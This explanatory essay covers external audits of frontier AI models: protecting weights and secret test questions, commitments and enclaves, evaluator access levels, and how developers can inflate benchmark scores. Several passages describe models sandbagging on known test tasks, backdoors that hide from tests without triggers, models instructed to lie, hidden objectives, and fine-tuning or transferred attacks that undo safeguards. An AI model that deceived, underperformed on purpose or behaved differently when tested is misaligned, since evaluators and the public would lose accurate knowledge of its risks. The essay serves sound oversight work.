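# Auditing frontier AI models when the developer keeps the weights and the evaluator keeps the test

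## The two secrets in a model audit and what has to be verified

An audit of an AI model is a test or inspection by someone outside the company that built it. The large AI companies test their own models before release and also invite non-profit research groups, government institutes and specialist firms to test them. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), these outside evaluations are now part of the risk assessments that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make before they deploy a model, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes them too. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model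 is safe* (2026).

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a program, called inference code, that runs a question through the weights to produce an answer. The developer produces the weights by training the model on text. Whoever has both the weights and the code has the model, but most customers have neither. They send text to the developer's computers through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, and get the answer back. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

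Suppose, here and below, that an evaluator has written 1,000 secret questions, the developer's model answers 700 correctly, and the evaluator wants to publish a score of 70%. The model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) at one byte each, so the weights fill one terabyte (1 TB). That size is realistic for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day); *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as growing beyond trillions of parameters. At a thousand characters each, the questions fill one megabyte, a millionth of the space the weights need.

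### Why each side keeps its secret

The developer's reasons for secrecy are mostly commercial. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the training cost of the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, and a competitor with a copy of the weights would get the result of that spending for free. Security matters too, because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The inference code is also worth protecting because it shows the architecture (how the model's layers fit together) and the sampling procedure (how the model picks each next word), and rivals could copy improvements in either.

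The evaluator's main worry is contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants in the developer's training data. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by training small models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a public set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to about ten copies, scores stayed near those of clean models. At around a hundred copies, they jumped to the maximum. The whole gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, so the models had memorised solutions without getting better at mathematics. The largest model had 344 million parameters, about one three-thousandth of the trillion in the example, and these copy counts may not apply at that scale. Within the range tested, larger models gained more from the same number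 of copies, though further training on fresh text reduced the gain.

A test of whether a model helps with chemical weapons or cyberattacks may also contain material that is too dangerous to publish. Scale AI, a data company, built 600 chemistry questions with a US government centre. Its policy head told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that the data had to be held out because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

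The evaluator also needs to keep the scoring method secret. If a developer knows that the evaluator will count only how many harmful requests a filter catches, it can tune the filter to block nearly everything, which raises the score but makes the filter worse. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had installed software that used steering-wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect the official test, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. An AI developer could cheat more easily, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score suits the developer better. One reason *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives for secrecy is that a developer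 who knew the tasks could train the model to underperform on exactly those tasks.

### The dilemma

Somebody's computer has to run the test, and whoever operates a computer can ordinarily read everything on it.

If the developer runs the test, it receives the 1,000 questions. The evaluator must then trust that the developer's staff used the agreed model, put every question to it, reported the true score and kept no copy of the questions. If the evaluator runs the test, the 1 TB of weights moves to the evaluator's machines, and the developer must trust that no employee copies the file and no intruder reaches it. Testing through the API lets the developer keep the weights, but the questions still arrive on the developer's computers as readable text. The developer may promise or sign a contract not to log them, and may well comply, but the evaluator has no way to check.

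Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, trace difficulties of this kind to what they call the copy problem. Once you share information, the recipient controls the copy, and only law or reputation limits what they do with it. Those limits are weak for the test questions, because one megabyte of text is easy to copy and a leak into a later training run could go unnoticed for years.

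In practice, the evaluator is usually the one to compromise. *Double Blind Evals*, whose authors come from Google, the software non-profit OpenMined and several evaluation bodies, reports no known case in which an outside evaluator received readable frontier weights to protect a benchmark. Developers' stronger bargaining position explains much of this. Bucknall and colleagues point out that outside evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, so a developer who dislikes the terms can walk away. They add that a badly drafted legal duty could reverse the imbalance and put the weights at risk.

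A neutral third party could hold both secrets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme along these lines in July 2026, as MeriTalk reported in *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Data owners submit test sets, developers submit models, and NIST provides a closed environment for testing the models on questions their developers have not seen. Both sides must then trust NIST. Trask and colleagues (2020) call this the recursive oversight problem, because each new overseer is another well-informed party who could misuse what it learns.

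### Mutual privacy

Bucknall and colleagues define the dilemma formally. Let I_M be everything the developer knows (M stands for "model owner") and I_E everything the evaluator knows. Each contains a private set, P_M or P_E, that its owner wants to keep from the other side. R_E is the part of I_M that the evaluator needs, and R_M is the part of I_E that the developer needs. A privacy problem exists when P_M ∩ R_E is non-empty, meaning the evaluator needs something the developer wants to hide, or when P_E ∩ R_M is non-empty, meaning the developer needs something the evaluator wants to hide. If both intersections are non-empty, the two parties have a mutual privacy problem.

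| | Wants to keep private | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture, training methods and data, exact version, sampling procedure, details of safeguards | Assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds and handles access securely |
| Evaluator | Questions, methods, metrics | Exact version, a version without safeguards, word probabilities, and for some tests the model's internals or training data |

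The evaluator may need the very things the developer hides, whereas the developer needs only assurance about the evaluator's conduct. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, but that exposes the test questions. Since the developer doesn't need to read the questions, a technical method might provide the assurance instead.

One of two objections Bucknall and colleagues consider is that evaluators need scrutiny as much as developers do, and a secret test is hard to scrutinise. They reply that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, with the degree of secrecy depending on how sensitive the test is. This is reasonable, but it again requires an overseer whom everyone has to trust.

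The other objection is that developers know their models best and could help if they saw the evaluator's methods. Anthropic staff wrote in 2023 that they could have made an audit by ARC, the group now called METR, more successful if they had known more about ARC's approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give the evaluator more access and information, and accept that the evaluator will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew. This protects the evaluator's independence but takes time that a short audit may not have.

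### What "this model scored 70%" asserts

Secrecy makes it hard to check the five claims in the published sentence: that the test used these weights, that it used these questions, that it used this code with these settings, that the run produced this result, and that the model now in use is the one that was tested. If any of these is false, the 70% doesn't mean what the reader thinks it means. Even if all five are true, the questions may not measure anything useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to generalize results much beyond the specific settings of a test.

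**These weights.** A developer might submit a model specially tuned for the test, but an honest change can also move the score. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and got 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At 16 bits, the same model scored 58.9%. They attribute the gap to the compression and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. The one byte per parameter in the running example is also a choice, so a claim about "the model" has to specify it.

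**These questions.** Contamination can break this link, and so can leaving out questions. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 problems in a software benchmark when it tested two of its models, because of what it called infrastructure challenges, as The Decoder reported in *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. If the developer left out the same proportion of the 1,000 secret questions, 46 would be missing. If the model had failed all 46, its 700 correct answers would give it a score of 73% instead of 70%.

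An audit has to verify which code and settings produced a score, because both can change it. An Epoch AI analysis, reported by The Decoder, found that one model's score on a set of science questions ranged from 74% to 80% depending on how the tester configured the run. On a programming benchmark, changing the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and steers it through a task) moved the score by up to 15 percentage points. Schaeffer and colleagues found a bug in a widely used test program that gave the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions only about 70%, so a model that reproduced those solutions perfectly would have received the same score. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark with a hidden portion, ties each private run to a fixed dataset version, code version, prompt version, judge model and decoding configuration, which is a fair minimum for any secret test.

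The reported result also has to be verified, because staff can mix up two runs when they transfer the score from the machine to the report, or run the test five times and publish the best score.

Without a reliable version identifier, an evaluator cannot tell whether customers are getting the model that was audited. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may have a commercial reason to swap versions, since the version that does best in an audit may not sell best.

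### Confidentiality and veracity

A model audit involves two guarantees, confidentiality and veracity. Confidentiality means that nobody learns a secret they were not supposed to learn. Veracity means that the stated computation is the one that was actually run. *Double Blind Evals* gives the example of an untrustworthy cloud company. The company could break confidentiality by reading its customer's data, or break veracity by pretending to run the customer's program while running another and sending back false results.

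Confidentiality and veracity can each hold without the other. If the developer published the weights and the evaluator published the questions, anyone with enough computing power could verify the score by repeating the test, but nothing would be confidential. If a sealed machine leaked nothing but ran a smaller model in place of the one being audited, the weights and questions would stay secret, but the score would be worthless. A company that describes an audit as "secure" could mean either guarantee, so it helps to ask which.

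The 2020 paper by Trask and colleagues makes finer distinctions, which it illustrates with a letter. The envelope hides the contents from the postman (input privacy). The writer leaves out whatever the recipient should not be able to infer (output privacy). A signature shows who wrote the letter (input verification), and an unbroken wax seal shows that nobody altered it on the way (output verification). Output privacy is easy to overlook in an audit, but the result itself can disclose private information. A count of correct answers between 0 and 1,000 carries at most ten bits, far too little to reconstruct a question. The full text of the model's answers, however, could reveal most of what the evaluator asked.

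### Fixing a file without showing it

Several of the five links depend on whether a file has changed. The parties can check this with a hash function, without showing the file. The function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 standard, and changing a single byte produces a completely different fingerprint. At 1 GB per second, hashing the 1 TB of weights takes about 17 minutes.

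A commitment is a value that the owner of a secret publishes in advance to fix the secret without revealing it. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) compares it to locking a secret in a tamper-proof vault and giving the vault away. The receiver cannot open the vault without the sender's help (the commitment is hiding), and the sender can no longer change what is inside (it is binding). In the usual construction, as in *MPCLeague* (2021), the owner joins the secret x to a random string r, hashes the result and publishes c = H(x‖r). To open the commitment, the owner reveals x and r, and anyone can recompute the hash. The random string protects secrets that are easy to guess. If the evaluator hashed only the letter of a multiple-choice answer, the developer could hash A, B, C and D and see which one matched.

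The developer should commit to the weights before seeing any question, so that it cannot tune the model to the test. The evaluator should commit to the questions and the scoring rule before seeing any answer, so that it cannot drop questions whose answers don't support the conclusion it wants. With a Merkle tree, which *PrivaDE* (2025) describes, the evaluator can later reveal one question and keep the rest secret. The evaluator commits to each question separately, hashes the commitments in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains, which it publishes. For 1,000 questions the tree has ten levels, so to settle a dispute over question 412, the evaluator needs to reveal only that question, its random string and ten hashes.

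A valid commitment doesn't show that the committed model was the one tested, because a developer can publish the hash of one model and run another. The hashing therefore has to happen as part of the test run. Schnabl and colleagues do this in an enclave, a sealed area of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read. The enclave hashes the model, the test code and the questions, then signs those hashes together with the score. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) computes the hashes within a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), each signed statement also covers the ones before it, so changing the model or any input invalidates every statement that follows.

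## Deciding how much access the audit question needs

Commitments fix which files a test used, but how much of the model the evaluator has to see depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. The model's answers are enough to report that it got 700 of 1,000 questions right. The evaluator needs much more access to report that the model has no hidden ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### Kinds of access

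A language model passes a question through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and the model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next word. A customer sees only the words the model picks. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call it black-box access when an evaluator can only choose the inputs and read the outputs. This is enough to run a question set or to write prompts by hand to provoke bad behaviour.

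Grey-box access adds some internal signals, most often word probabilities, which an API returns as logarithms (log-probabilities). These make a test less noisy. Suppose the model gives the right letter of a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.6. An evaluator can calculate that figure from one log-probability, but would need many sampled answers to estimate it.

White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, activations and gradients. Gradients show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output, so the evaluator can use them to calculate which prompts will break the model's safeguards instead of guessing. White-box access also allows fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, so the evaluator can check whether a little extra training brings out a dangerous skill. Full white-box access lets the evaluator copy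 the weights, but most of these techniques don't require a copy. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets the evaluator run any analysis it likes but not copy the weights. The restriction on copying may matter more than any other to a developer protecting a 1 TB file of weights.

Outside-the-box access covers material beyond the model itself, such as training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. An evaluator with access to the training data can search it for the test questions, which is the most direct check for contamination. However, searching on the developer's computers would expose the questions unless they were somehow hidden.

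Access labels such as "white-box" and "grey-box" are not standard. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* counts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. An audit agreement should therefore list the permitted operations rather than rely on a label.

### Why black-box access may be too little

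Casper and colleagues' central argument is that an evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. One harmful answer proves that a failure exists, but a thousand safe answers are weak evidence about untested prompts. A model with a backdoor, which misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears, would pass every test that lacks the trigger.

Gradients help by guiding the search for attacks, often to prompts that look like gibberish and that a human tester would be unlikely to think of. An evaluator without gradients can get some of the same benefit by building an attack on an openly available model and trying it on the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way. This slightly weakens the case for white-box access, though the attack may not work on the closed model.

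Fine-tuning matters because a model that refuses every dangerous request in an API test may still have the knowledge to answer. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. Someone who stole the weights could use such training to bring out that knowledge.

Casper and colleagues' argument from interpretability (the study of what a model's internal numbers represent) is less convincing. Their example is sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. With black-box access, an auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the replies. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can also train a classifier to detect which of the two the user claimed to be. If no classifier can detect this, the model probably isn't adjusting its replies to the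 user's politics. But a capable model will usually retain what a user has just told it, so classifiers will rarely fail, and one that does may just be poorly made. Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has scaled a thorough analysis to large models.

### Why it is still the minimum

Companies have an interest in arguing that auditors need less access. Casper and colleagues quote Google's claim, made while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, that there will always be better ways to verify a system's performance than "direct access to source code", and they call it unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a more careful case for black-box testing. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model "skeleton" (its architecture without the weights) and the trained model. Access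 to the first three cannot establish how a model behaves, because the same data, procedure or architecture can yield models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. The audit is of the trained model, so a developer cannot substitute documents for letting the evaluator query it.

Black-box access is the weakest form of access to the trained model, but Cen and Alur see advantages in it. It reveals little about how the developer built the system. The auditor can test situations that haven't yet arisen, and the same audit works on several developers' models and still works if the architecture changes. The audit is also easy to repeat. Testing a company's human recruiters in the same way would mean gathering them all to judge invented applications, and the recruiters could easily misreport their preferences.

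A black-box audit of an AI system is faithful to how the system would behave in practice only if the developer returns the model's real answers and serves the same model to customers. The Volkswagen case shows why an auditor shouldn't assume either, so Cen and Alur overstate when they say that a black-box audit is guaranteed to be faithful.

They do accept that black-box tests have blind spots, among them the developer's intentions and working practices. Around 2017, for example, one of the formulas that ranked posts in Facebook's News Feed gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". Nobody could have learned the reasons for that choice by studying the feed. The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower.

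Cen and Alur propose deciding how much more access an audit needs by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, as a court does, and asks what evidence would overturn it at an agreed error rate. Suppose the presumption is that the model's true accuracy is no higher than 65%. If it were exactly 65%, the model would score at least 70 out of 100 by chance about one time in six, and at least 700 out of 1,000 about one time in 2,000. In this case, an evaluator with only 100 questions should ask for more questions rather than for the weights, which would add little.

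The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither argues that black-box access is always enough or that every audit needs the weights. They disagree about how much deeper access adds, and researchers can measure that.

### Measuring what access adds

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, vary three resources together. Access ranges from the model's output alone, to its raw scores or log-probabilities, to its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Data is the number of queries. Compute is the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds. If a combination with more queries and less access does as well as one with fewer queries and more access, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

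**Fairness.** The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person x, and A marks the person's group. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers on synthetic data, varying the size of the gap by rewarding or penalising it to different degrees. The probe then estimated the gap for classifiers it had not been trained on, using between 4 and 100 queries and the model's responses. The researchers scored the probe by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one.

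More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes of 10,000 parameters or more. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The benefit of a larger probe probably comes partly from the design, since the probe's input grew with the number of queries and left the smallest probes only one or two neurons wide. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates, because the gap is the difference between two averages of outputs. An auditor could also subtract one observed average from the other without any neural network.

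**Manipulated responses.** For the second task, they trained 1,500 classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer. When asked about input x, the developer returns the model's response to a nearby input that has the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The probe has to detect whether a response is honest. Its score is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

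With the predictions alone, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over all query counts and probe sizes, adding the raw score raised this by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05, for a total of roughly 0.69. More queries didn't help much after about 100 per model. No number of queries made up for the missing access, and Cen and Alur's guarantee of faithfulness fails in this situation.

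The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant where the developer picked the nearest input with the opposite prediction and didn't match the confidence, the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. A more determined developer might also fake the activations, since the developer supplies them. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than flipping one output, but they didn't test it.

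**Lies.** The third task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction, and was trained on between 100 and 3,000 labelled transcripts. The table gives its average AUROC at the largest probe size.

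| Model | Reply text, 3,000 transcripts | Plus log-probabilities, 3,000 | Plus one hidden layer, only 100 | Plus one hidden layer, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave better results than 3,000 without any, but the difference varied a lot between models. On Qwen, no number of transcripts tested came close to making up for the lack of a layer. On Gemma, 3,000 transcripts with the text alone did about as well as 100 with a layer, and on Mistral, 3,000 with log-probabilities did better. Each layer beyond the first added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. For this task, then, access to one layer gives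 an evaluator most of the benefit of access to the activations.

The probes did much worse on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows a fact when the user states a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model under similar pressure picked a different multiple-choice answer from its usual one, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). For probes that used hidden layers, more transcripts slightly worsened average performance on these other kinds of lies. More access also worsened performance on the multiple-choice lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes learn something particular to the training lies, perhaps traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor rarely knows in advance how a model will lie, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how the probes would perform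 in a real audit.

These experiments test only part of the argument for white-box access, because the probes read activations but never used gradients or fine-tuning. The figures are lower bounds, since a better method might get more out of the same access. The first two tasks also involved very small classifiers.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes an auditing game that comes closer to a real investigation. Teams had to find an objective hidden in a language model. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data found it, but the team limited to the API did not. This supports the view that deep access can reveal what questioning misses, but it doesn't show that the weights were decisive, because the successful team also had the training data.

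### Access levels

An evaluator negotiating with a developer needs to turn all this into a list of requests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* provides one, grouped into three access levels (AL1 to AL3). The levels cover information and time as well as access to the model, and each level includes the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
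|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, versions from different points in training, a version without refusal training, reasoning traces, a switch for the safety filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, tools, statements about internal results, design and performance of safeguards | Tool and sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
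| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues, who proposed the levels, match them to three standards in the EU's code of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their own interpretation, and the code can be read in other ways. Even AL1 requires far more than a customer gets, although its model access is only black-box. Developers have often given outside evaluators less time than AL1 requires. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they had about a week.

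They consider AL2 feasible for frontier companies. The main technical worry is that an evaluator could infer parts of the architecture from log-probabilities. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. AL3 was therefore a proposal for future audits, and the evidence for its benefits came from open models.

They also warn that model access, information and time don't substitute for one another in general. For example, even the full training dataset may not help an evaluator find a backdoor through an API. Goyal and colleagues found that queries can replace access, but only for some tasks and models. An evaluator should therefore start with the claim it wants to publish and ask for the least access that could support it.

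The table applies this to ten common claims, using the arguments and experiments above. The later entries are judgements, since nobody has tested most of them on a frontier model.

| Claim | Least access that can support it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 70% on these questions | Black-box queries to an identified version | Covers only these questions and settings |
| Average outputs for two groups differ by less than a stated amount | Black-box, with enough queries for each group | Other populations may differ |
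| Some prompt makes the model do X | Black-box; one repeatable example is enough | Gives no rate of failure |
| The filter, and not the model, stops most attacks | Black-box, with a switch for the filter | New attacks may get through |
| The model lacks dangerous skill X | A version without refusals or filters, plus fine-tuning | A better method might still bring the skill out |
| Each reply came from the question the evaluator sent | Activations, including the first layer, or independent proof of the computation | The developer could fake activations |
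| The model did not lie in this test | One hidden layer; for some models, thousands of labelled transcripts | Doesn't extend to other kinds of lie |
| A search found no hidden objective or backdoor | White-box access and training data | Cannot prove that none exists |
| The developer did not train on the test questions | The complete training data | Reworded copies are hard to find |
| The developer knew of a risk and acted on it | Internal test results and documents | Records may be incomplete |

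## Judging a benchmark score that the developer produced

When a developer runs a benchmark on its own model and reports the score, often nobody outside the company sees the model's answers. The developer can mislead readers without inventing a number, because it chooses which version of the model to report, how to run it and which test results to publish. It may also have trained the model on the questions.

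### Choosing the best of many versions

A model that can answer 70% of a certain kind of question won't get exactly 700 right in every set of 1,000. The standard error measures this chance variation. It is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Here it comes to √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points.

Suppose the developer has 27 variants of the model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and publishes only the highest score. If the errors are independent, the highest score is expected to be about 2.0 standard errors, or 2.9 points, above the average. The developer would therefore typically report about 73% for a variant that is no better than the rest. The expected excess is 0.8 points for the best of two variants and 2.2 points for the best of ten. On a test of only 100 questions, it would be about 9 points for the best of 27.

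The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the variants share most of their training and answer the same questions. If the correlation between any two variants' errors is ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves it to about 1.45 points. If the variants also differ in ability, part of the winner's lead is real. Testing the winner on fresh questions would separate that part from the error, since on average only the real part would remain.

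The figure of 27 comes from a study of Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins, its losses and its opponents' strength. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 to look for models that companies were testing anonymously. They counted 27 variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. Companies could keep the scores of unreleased variants private.

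Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard, so they could test the effect directly. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their simulation is harder to rely on because the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and at about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

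LMArena, which operates the Arena, disputed the findings in a reply titled *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It attributed the gap between the identical copies to ordinary statistical noise. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and defended private testing as a way to find the best model. LMArena did promise that if more than ten models had been tested in parallel before a release, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

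LMArena is right about the identical copies, whose ratings each had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. But a company exploits that noise when it picks its highest score. If the margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would initially be rated about 20 points too high. New votes would gradually correct an Arena rating, but they can't correct a score on a fixed set of questions. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score permanently and limiting how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

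### Choosing how to run the test

Most of what a reader needs to know about the harness, the software and settings used to run a test, fits on one page. *SWE-bench Verified*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, is a good example. It covers a benchmark of 500 real software problems that a model must fix. Epoch publishes its prompt, the tools it gives the model and the limits on how much text the model can read and write. It also lists 16 problems it leaves out because they don't run reliably on its machines, and calculates that omitting them could change a score by at most 3.2 points.

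Epoch also cuts off internet access and deletes the later history of each software project, because that history contains the human fix. A developer that left the history in place could truthfully report a high score for a model that had looked up the answers. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and text limits and re-ran important models. Their scores rose significantly, though the models had not changed.

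A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each question. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it solved eight problems at least once, so its score with two attempts (called pass@2) was 17%. In the running example, a second attempt would raise the score to 91% if the model had a 70% chance on every question, but would leave it at 70% if the model always solved the same 700 questions.

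Developers can also leave out whole benchmarks. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each will lead on about ten by chance, and a developer that publishes only its ten wins will appear to have the better model. A developer that has a good reason for dropping a benchmark should publish that reason. OpenAI did so in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were also broken.

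### How much contamination raises a score

OpenAI's second reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified was that it found models had seen at least some of the material in training. It used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, each model could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task description. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this exposure had added to the models' scores.

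Researchers can measure how much contamination raises a score by training a model on test questions on purpose. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) analysed Llama 2 models that other researchers had fine-tuned on the questions of four public benchmarks. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on reworded versions, then subtracted the same gap for a clean model. Training on the test questions added 18.7 points on average, and a single pass through them added 6.2 points. Training on the benchmarks' legitimate practice questions added nothing.

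*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a smaller gain from contamination for a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model averaged 53.3% after training on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples. The gain was 18 points on one mathematics competition and zero on another. The same model reached 61.2% after training on 1.2 million clean examples, so contamination produced part of the improvement that came from using a much larger clean dataset.

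A developer may also contaminate a model without copying any test questions into its training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, for differently worded problems that teach the solution to a test question. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, both programming benchmarks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

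To measure the effect, the researchers trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The rewordings made up about four in every 10,000 training examples, which the researchers estimate is a realistic rate. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on the half that the models had not seen. The rate may not be realistic for MuSR, since the search found no matches for MuSR in Olmo's data. Still, the result suggests that if a developer holds out part of a benchmark as a clean check, the score on that part may be inflated too.

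The gains that Schaeffer and colleagues measured disappeared on reworded questions, but their models were much smaller than the ones Spiesberger and colleagues trained on step-by-step solutions. Rewording a test can therefore expose memorised answers, but a good score on the reworded version doesn't prove that the model never trained on the test. Xiao and Cheng found the same limitation in their method, which missed every model trained on the reworded questions.

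Comparisons between models may suffer less than the scores. When Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 publicly available models on original and reworded questions, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places, although one gained 16.4 points on a set of school mathematics problems. Their method can't measure inflation common to all the models, because it cancels out any inflation that the baseline model shares. The tests in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), which delete, rewrite and add noise to parts of the problems, suggest that suspicious gains are widespread and differ between models. Even an unchanged ranking is little help to an evaluator who wants to know whether a score of 70% is accurate.

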